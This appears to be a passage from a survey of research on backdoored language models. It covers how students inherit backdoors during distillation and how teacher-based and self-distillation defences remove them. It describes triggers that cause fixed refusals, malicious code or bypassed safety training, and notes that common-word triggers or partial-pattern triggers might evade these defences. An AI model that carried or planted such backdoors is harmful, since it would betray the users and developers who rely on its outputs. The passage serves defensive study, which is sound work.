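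| Threshold | ASR | Following instructions (IFEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| 0.0025 | 15.0 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
| 0.01 | 31.7 | 75.0 | 62.8 |
| 0.02 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 64.3 |

The comparison leaves out the scores of an undefended student, so the total drop in scores from the defense is unknown. Choosing the threshold without knowing the trigger is as hard as choosing $\beta$ in attention distillation.

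A more basic limit is that the defence looks for uncommon words, which is what the triggers in this experiment were. It would probably not remove a trigger made of common words, so both versions of the prompt would contain the trigger and the teacher's probabilities would hardly differ between them.

### Selectivity

A high ASR shows that the student responds to the trigger, but it doesn't show that the trigger is what matters. The student might respond to any odd string. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, measure the difference with selectivity. If $A$ is the rate at which a model gives the attacker's output on prompts with the exact trigger, and $C_1$ to $C_6$ are the rates with six other strings in the same place, selectivity is

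$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j.$$

If a model refuses 95% of prompts containing the trigger and 5% of prompts containing other strings, its selectivity is 90 points. If it refused 95% of both, its ASR would be the same but its selectivity would be zero.

The trigger was a meaningless two-letter string, and the teachers responded to it with a fixed refusal. The other strings also had two letters. For one set of teachers, the trigger appeared at random places in the prompt, and for the other set it always appeared at the end. The students were smaller models from the same families, trained on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. They learned from both the teacher's text and its probabilities. Only answers that began with the exact refusal counted as refusals. The table gives averages over three teachers, with refusal rates in percentages and selectivity in points.

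| Model and trigger position | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, other strings | Student, trigger | Student, other strings | Student's selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama, end | 100 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
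| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 | 80.5 | 77.1 |

Students often ended up with a backdoor unlike their teacher's. The Llama teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused 70.6% of prompts with a different string, but their students refused only 5.8%, so the students' backdoor was much narrower. The Gemma students trained with the trigger at random positions had a broader backdoor than their teachers, refusing prompts with other strings almost twice as often. The Qwen students trained with random positions barely learned the backdoor, and refused prompts with the trigger no more often than other prompts.

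The last column shows students trained without a teacher on the same 3,000 prompts. The clean prompts were paired with human-written answers, and the 150 triggered ones with the attacker's refusal. Llama and Gemma students learned the end-of-prompt backdoor from these 150 examples almost as well as they did from a poisoned teacher. This explains why the three Llama students all reached a selectivity of about 91 points even though their teachers ranged from 9 to 61. A developer who found this backdoor in a student and replaced only the teacher might find it again in the next student.

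Fu and colleagues' on-policy students couldn't have learned the backdoor from poisoned examples, because they received prompts without answers. In sequence and logit distillation, however, students may learn most of the backdoor from those examples, and measuring how much requires training a student without a teacher.

The small Qwen student's selectivity depended on its teacher. With the trigger at the end, it was 1.3 points without a teacher, 39.8 when the student trained on the teacher's text, and 51.3 when it also saw the teacher's probabilities. Every triggered prompt was paired with the same refusal with or without the teacher, so the 38.5-point gap between the first two results must come from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student learns text from a related model more easily than human writing, leaving more capacity for the poisoned examples. They haven't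 tested this by rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style.

The training data also determined where in the prompt the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end still refused 44% to 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of those prompts, but 85% to 88% of prompts with the trigger at the end. Someone who tested these students only with the trigger in the middle would have thought that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

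When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was within half a point of zero in every family. The Qwen student's selectivity for the end-of-prompt trigger was below one point with 60 triggered prompts and 51.3 with 150. The total was always 3,000 prompts, so it is unclear whether the number of triggered prompts or their share of the data matters.

### What a developer should test

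A developer should test the student itself with more than the usual safety questions, because Luo and colleagues' students got better at handling ordinary harmful requests while they were learning the backdoor. The developer won't know the trigger but can insert unrelated strings and combinations of common words at the start, middle and end of ordinary prompts, then compare how the teacher and student respond. This would quickly expose a broad backdoor like that of the Qwen teachers, which refused almost any prompt with two stray letters at the end. It could easily miss a backdoor as narrow as the Llama students', so a clean result is only weak evidence that the student has no backdoor.

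Fu and colleagues' comparison of original and rewritten prompts could also be used to check the distillation prompts before training. If replacing one word with a synonym sharply changes the teacher's probabilities, the developer should inspect that prompt and others that contain the word. The developer can also train one student without the teacher, as Sumit and colleagues recommend, and another on the teacher's text alone. If the student trained without the teacher shows the same unwanted behaviour, the fault is in the data. If only the student trained on the teacher's probabilities shows it, the developer can switch to text, although text-only distillation on large datasets still needs testing against De Muri and colleagues' common-word triggers.

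It would also be worth running the whole process once on a copy of the teacher in which the developer has planted a harmless backdoor, such as replying in French to a chosen combination of words. Because the developer knows the trigger, they can measure its ASR in the student. This test can show how much of a known backdoor gets through with the developer's own prompts, learning rate and number of epochs, but not whether the original teacher is poisoned.

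## Using a teacher to repair a poisoned language model

A new student often does not inherit its teacher's backdoor, as in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, but the student is usually smaller and less capable than the original model. Researchers have therefore also tried to repair the original model with a teacher, as Li and colleagues did for image classifiers.

Distillation defenses designed for image classifiers don't carry over directly to language models. Text has no image grid from which to build an attention map. A classifier picks from a short list of labels, but a language model can give many acceptable answers, so the defender often has no single correct output to train on. Training every weight of a large model is expensive, so developers often train only LoRA weights, which may leave the backdoor untouched. A defender who downloads a large model also rarely has a clean one of comparable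 strength to use as the teacher.

### Attention alignment in BERT

The closest equivalent of the image method is *MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025), which works on BERT, a small language model that developers fine-tune to classify text. *MBTSAD* still uses a partly clean copy to teach the poisoned original, but it replaces the spatial map with the transformer's attention weights, which set how much each word draws on every other word. For a six-word sentence, each attention head in a layer has a 6×6 table of weights. The defender sums the squared weights over the heads, then compares teacher and student as in the image method.

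The full loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{att}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hid}}$$

The first part compares attention weights, the second trains the student on correct labels, and the third matches the raw outputs of every layer.

The defender trains the teacher on altered text. For each clean example, the defender makes three copies, splits some of the words in the copies in two ("funny" becomes "fu nny") and keeps the correct label. Ding and colleagues chose this alteration because it disturbed the poisoned model's predictions more than the others they tried. Training on it may therefore change the teacher more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

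Ding and colleagues tested the method against three attacks on models that classify film reviews, using 20% of the clean training data. They report that it weakened the backdoors about as well as defences that need BERT's original weights, and that it preserved accuracy. That would make it useful for a modified or compressed model whose original weights aren't available. But they set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each attack, which is also a problem with attention distillation for images.

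It is also unclear how much the attention weights contribute to removing the backdoor. An image network's attention map includes the lower right corner, where the trigger would go, even when the photograph is clean. But the map for a clean sentence has no entry for a rare trigger word, so alignment can't directly reduce the attention weights from other words to the trigger. The student also trains at 25 times the teacher's learning rate, which may disrupt the backdoor regardless of the teacher's attention.

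### A small clean teacher for a large model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use a weak clean teacher because a strong one is hard to find. Their method, W2SDefense, still aligns the student's internal features with those of a cleaner network, but it doesn't use attention maps or derive the teacher from the poisoned model.

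1. Download a clean BERT, which has 110 million parameters, from its official source. Add a linear layer that converts its features to the length of the large model's features.
2. Fine-tune all the teacher's weights on clean, labelled examples of the task.
3. Add LoRA weights to the poisoned model and train only those, on the same examples. The student learns to give the correct label and to match the teacher's probabilities and final features.

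The linear layer is necessary because BERT represents each token with 768 numbers and LLaMA3-8B, one of the students, uses 4,096. If $h_T$ and $h_S$ are the final features of teacher and student, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights of the linear layer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \beta\,T^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S) + \gamma\,\mathrm{mean}\big(\|h_S - (W h_T + b)\|_2^2\big).$$

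Zhao and colleagues poisoned LLaMA3-8B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 poisoned examples for each backdoor. The trigger was the letters "mn" (BadNets), a sentence about watching a 3D film (InSent) or an unusual sentence structure (SynAttack). The models classified film reviews (SST-2), product reviews (CR) and news articles (AG's News). The table shows percentages averaged over the three models and compares W2SDefense with training LoRA weights on the same clean labels without a teacher.

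| Task | Attack | ASR, LoRA alone | ASR, W2SDefense | ACC, LoRA alone | ACC, W2SDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BadNets | 97.5 | 5.2 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
| Film reviews | InSent | 91.1 | 10.2 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Film reviews | SynAttack | 19.8 | 15.7 | 96.1 | 95.8 |
| Product reviews | BadNets | 95.4 | 5.8 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Product reviews | InSent | 94.0 | 11.2 | 93.1 | 91.6 |
| Product reviews | SynAttack | 20.3 | 13.5 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
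| News | BadNets | 93.4 | 7.7 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| News | InSent | 93.9 | 16.6 | 93.2 | 91.3 |
| News | SynAttack | 89.2 | 33.6 | 92.4 | 92.2 |

W2SDefense greatly weakened the two attacks that insert words or a sentence, and average accuracy across all nine rows fell by only about 0.6 points. It did worst against SynAttack on news, where Vicuna's ASR was still 46.8%. On reviews, LoRA alone had already reduced SynAttack's ASR to about 20%. Some of the remaining ASR is probably ordinary error, because SynAttack rewrites sentences awkwardly, which may also confuse a clean model.

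The method also worked with GPT-2 as the teacher, leaving an ASR of at most 4.62% for BadNets on film reviews. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the ASR stayed below 7%. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model may be a copying error, because they match the main results for LLaMA3 rather than those for Qwen.

### How much the teacher adds to clean labels

The teacher makes a large difference when the defender trains only LoRA weights, since clean labels alone left most of these backdoors almost intact. Zhao and colleagues also added the parts of the loss separately for InSent on film reviews. The figures are ASR in percent.

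| What the student learns from | LLaMA3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 99.89 | 90.21 | 83.06 |
| Labels and the teacher's probabilities | 84.27 | 91.20 | 68.54 |
| Labels and the teacher's features | 5.39 | 5.83 | 32.56 |
| All three | 9.13 | 10.89 | 10.89 |

The teacher's probabilities added little. On clean reviews, a good teacher's probabilities are close to the correct labels, which the poisoned model already predicts well. A small BERT's features are very different from the large student's, so the student must reorganise its final layer to match them, even when all its predictions are correct. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points when the student learned from labels and features.

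This doesn't show that the repair depends on what the teacher has learned. Any strong constraint on the final layer might break the connection between the trigger and the attacker's label. Aligning the student with an untrained BERT, or with a poisoned one, would help separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that alignment increases the information in the student's features about the correct output. But a model can have highly informative features on clean text and still respond to a trigger.

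For two of the three models, training more of the weights achieved much of the same improvement without a teacher. Zhao and colleagues compared defenses against BadNets on film reviews, and they list ordinary fine-tuning, presumably of all the weights, separately from LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 7.37% in LLaMA3 and 17.38% in Vicuna, compared with 2.20% and 6.27% for W2SDefense. In Qwen2.5, though, fine-tuning left 80.74% and W2SDefense 7.04%. The teacher therefore seems most valuable when the developer lacks the resources to train the whole model, or when doing so fails to remove the backdoor.

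A defender could also use the small teacher as the classifier. Repairing the large model is worthwhile only if it is more accurate than the teacher or can do things the teacher can't.

### From labels to free text

A small classifier, such as a BERT trained on film reviews, can't guide text generation in the same way, because it outputs probabilities for "positive" and "negative" rather than for the next word. For a test on summarising Chinese radiology reports, Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced BERT with a smaller model of the same architecture as the student. The attacker's target output was a phrase meaning that the patient needed no special concern. The ASR was 95.62% after LoRA alone and 0.19% after W2SDefense. On mathematics problems, where the attacker's target answer was always 0, the ASR after W2SDefense was about 3%.

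These results extend the method to written answers, but only on narrow tasks. The attacker wanted one fixed output, and the defender had a correct answer for every training example. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the method on a general assistant. Repairing one would require a small clean model that writes well enough to serve as the teacher, and suitable answers to a wide range of requests.

### The poisoned model as its own teacher

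A poisoned model can supply the clean answers itself, as long as its prompts contain no trigger. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a poisoned teacher hardly weakened the backdoor in its student, but both networks were given only clean images. If the student's prompt contains the trigger and the teacher's doesn't, the teacher's normal answer can be used to correct the student. The defender needs the trigger for this, but not a clean model or labels.

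Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, combine a search for the trigger with this kind of self-distillation. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, predicts all of them at once, and fills them in over several steps. It can also predict a blanked-out word in the prompt. Their method, UNMASK, uses both abilities to give each token in a prompt two scores:

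- Influence measures how much the predicted answer changes when the defender blanks out the token. It is the average KL divergence over the five answer positions that change most.
- Independence measures how poorly the surrounding text explains the token. If the model gives the token a probability $c$ when it sees the rest of the prompt and $m$ when the whole prompt is blank, the score is $m/(m+c)$.

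Suppose a word has a probability of 0.0001 in a blank prompt. If the surrounding sentence raises this to 0.01, the independence score is about 0.01. If the sentence lowers it to 0.000001, the score is about 0.99. The method multiplies the two scores and treats the token with the highest product as the suspected trigger if that product exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts.

The defender then freezes a copy of the poisoned model as the teacher, $T$, and trains the original as the student, $S$. For a clean prompt $x$ and the same prompt with the trigger inserted, $x^\tau$, the loss is

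$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{L}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_j(x)\,\|\,S_j(x^\tau)\big) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_j(x)\,\|\,S_j(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $j$ runs over the $L$ positions in the answer. The first term trains the student to answer the triggered prompt as the teacher answers the clean one, and the second preserves its answers to clean prompts. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and trained only LoRA weights, for 600 steps on 512 unlabelled instructions.

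The tests covered 40 poisoned models. The backdoors made the models insert malicious code, bypass their safety training, mention content the attacker had chosen or produce fixed statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The repair reduced the average attack success rate across twelve groups of tests from 95% to 1%. Another language model rated the answers to clean prompts, on average, at 3.57 out of 5 before the repair and 3.56 after it, although one model's rating fell from 3.76 to 3.38.

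The teacher has to behave well without the trigger. Most of the poisoned models gave the attacker's output on at most 4% of clean prompts, but one complied with 18% of harmful requests without the trigger. After self-distillation, that model's attack success rate (ASR) on triggered requests was 5%. If it had copied the teacher's clean behaviour exactly, its ASR would have been about 18%, so the training must have changed more than the response to the trigger.

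UNMASK flagged 99.3% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones, and it usually located the trigger correctly. But it examines prompts as they arrive, so the defender can begin the repair only after receiving one that contains the trigger. Finding the trigger this way depends on a diffusion model's ability to fill in blanks, but the repair could in principle work on any language model if the defender knew the trigger.

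### If the recovered trigger is wrong

Wang and colleagues don't report a repair with the wrong trigger, but the loss gives a good idea of what would happen. The teacher and student are identical before training, so the second term is zero. The first term measures how much the inserted word changes the model's answer.

Suppose there are only two possible first words, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 on a clean prompt. If the real trigger changes the student's probabilities to 0.03 and 0.97, the divergence is about 3.1, and training strongly corrects the student. If a harmless word changes them only to 0.94 and 0.06, the divergence is about 0.001, so training has almost nothing to correct and the backdoor would probably survive.

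The defender can also use this to check a suspected trigger. If the trigger barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts, it is probably wrong or incomplete. Mistaking a word that should affect the answer for a trigger could do more damage. If the search picked out "French" in a request for a translation, for example, training would teach the model to ignore it.

Triggers of several words are another risk, because UNMASK reports only the most suspicious token, and inserting that token alone during the repair might not activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested triggers of two and three tokens, but only to see whether UNMASK could detect them. With one three-token trigger, it detected just 61% of triggered prompts in the hardest setting.

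Training against one trigger sometimes removes a different backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied ordinary language models that each contained up to eight backdoors. They trained each model on normal text with one trigger inserted and the normal continuation unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect.

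Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly remained after the others were removed. Many of the backdoors in Wang and colleagues' experiments are of this kind, so using a wrong trigger would be unlikely to remove them. Bouger and colleagues also used three uncommon words for every trigger, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore that general pattern. They suggest that a developer could plant a backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing unknown ones too. That would avoid the search for a trigger, but the developer would be unsure which backdoors were gone.

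*DUP* (2025) repairs a model by training the student's LoRA weights to move its predictions away from the poisoned teacher's on suspected poisoned examples, while training on correctly labeled clean examples to preserve accuracy. In a task with two labels, moving away from the wrong label leads to the right one, but a model that writes free text could move to countless other wrong answers. A clean answer to copy would therefore be much more informative for such a model.

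### Robot policies

The same self-distillation can repair vision-language-action policies, which control robots by taking in camera images and a written instruction and outputting movements. *TMT* (2026) is mainly about detecting backdoors in these policies, but it includes a repair in which a frozen copy of the poisoned policy teaches the original.

Each action changes what the camera sees next, so the two networks can't simply work through the task separately. The defender sets up two versions of the same scene, one with the trigger and one without. At each step, the teacher chooses an action from the clean scene, and the robot performs it in both. This produces matching pairs of observations, $o$ and $\tilde{o}$. With $u$ as the instruction, $\pi$ as the teacher and $\pi_\psi$ as the student, the loss is

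$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2 + \|\pi_\psi(\tilde{o},u)-\pi(o,u)\|^2\Big].$$

The attacks made a simulated robot fail its task (BadVLA), pick up a "toxic box" (GoBA) or open its gripper too early (DropVLA). The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed its original task.

| Attack | Clean scene, before | Triggered scene, before | Clean scene, after | Triggered scene, after |
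|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| GoBA | 95.0 | 0.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| DropVLA | 94.0 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 95.5 |

The table counts completed tasks, so it is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate. The repaired policy also controlled the robot throughout each test, although it had trained only on situations that its teacher's actions produced.

The repair requires knowing the trigger well enough to build a scene that contains it. TMT's detector raises an alarm when the policy's internal activity looks unusual, but it doesn't identify the object or word responsible. According to the paper, the repair results are preliminary.

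### Rewriting a poisoned dataset

A defender who has the poisoned training set can get triggered examples without identifying the trigger. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models that answer questions about images. Its method, DiSP, hides parts of each image in the training set and has the poisoned model rewrite the answers. The model then trains on the full images with the rewritten answers. This is a form of sequence distillation in which the teacher and student start as the same model.

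For each image token, which represents a small part of the picture, the defender estimates how much hiding it would change the predicted answer. If $\Delta e_i$ is the change in the model's input when a blank replaces token $i$, the estimate is

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta e_i^{\top} J_i^{\top} F J_i\,\Delta e_i.$$

$J_i$ describes how the model's logits respond to small changes in that token, and $F$ converts changes in the logits into a change in KL divergence. The defender hides the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of tokens, depending on the model. These should include the trigger, because a backdoor usually makes the model very confident about the attacker's answer from the first step.

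Wan and colleagues compared DiSP with perfect filtering, in which the defender somehow removes every poisoned example before retraining. The default trigger was a small black square. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Attacker's aim | Before | Perfect filtering | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | Refuse to answer | 98.5 | 95.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaDA-V | Insert a fixed string | 92.5 | 74.5 | 0.5 |
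| LLaDA-V | Call a dog a boat | 94.5 | 78.5 | 0.5 |
| LaViDa | Refuse to answer | 93.5 | 59.5 | 1.5 |
| LaViDa | Insert a fixed string | 93.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LaViDa | Call a dog a boat | 90.0 | 26.0 | 1.0 |

Perfect filtering often failed because clean examples alone don't teach the model how to respond to the trigger. DiSP instead keeps the triggered images and pairs them with normal answers, which corrects the model's response directly. When Wan and colleagues had the poisoned model rewrite the answers without hiding any tokens, or while hiding randomly chosen ones, the ASR stayed at 88% or higher. The poisoned model is evidently a useful teacher only when something stops it from responding to the trigger.

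DiSP also cut the ASR of a trigger blended into the whole image from 93.0% to 0.5%. This is surprising because hiding 30% of the tokens leaves most of the pattern visible. The backdoor may need nearly all of the pattern to work. If so, an attacker could try to train a backdoor that responds to any part of it.

In all these experiments, both the attack and the repair trained only the projector, a small component that converts image features into inputs for the language model. A backdoor that is spread through the language model's own weights could be harder to remove.
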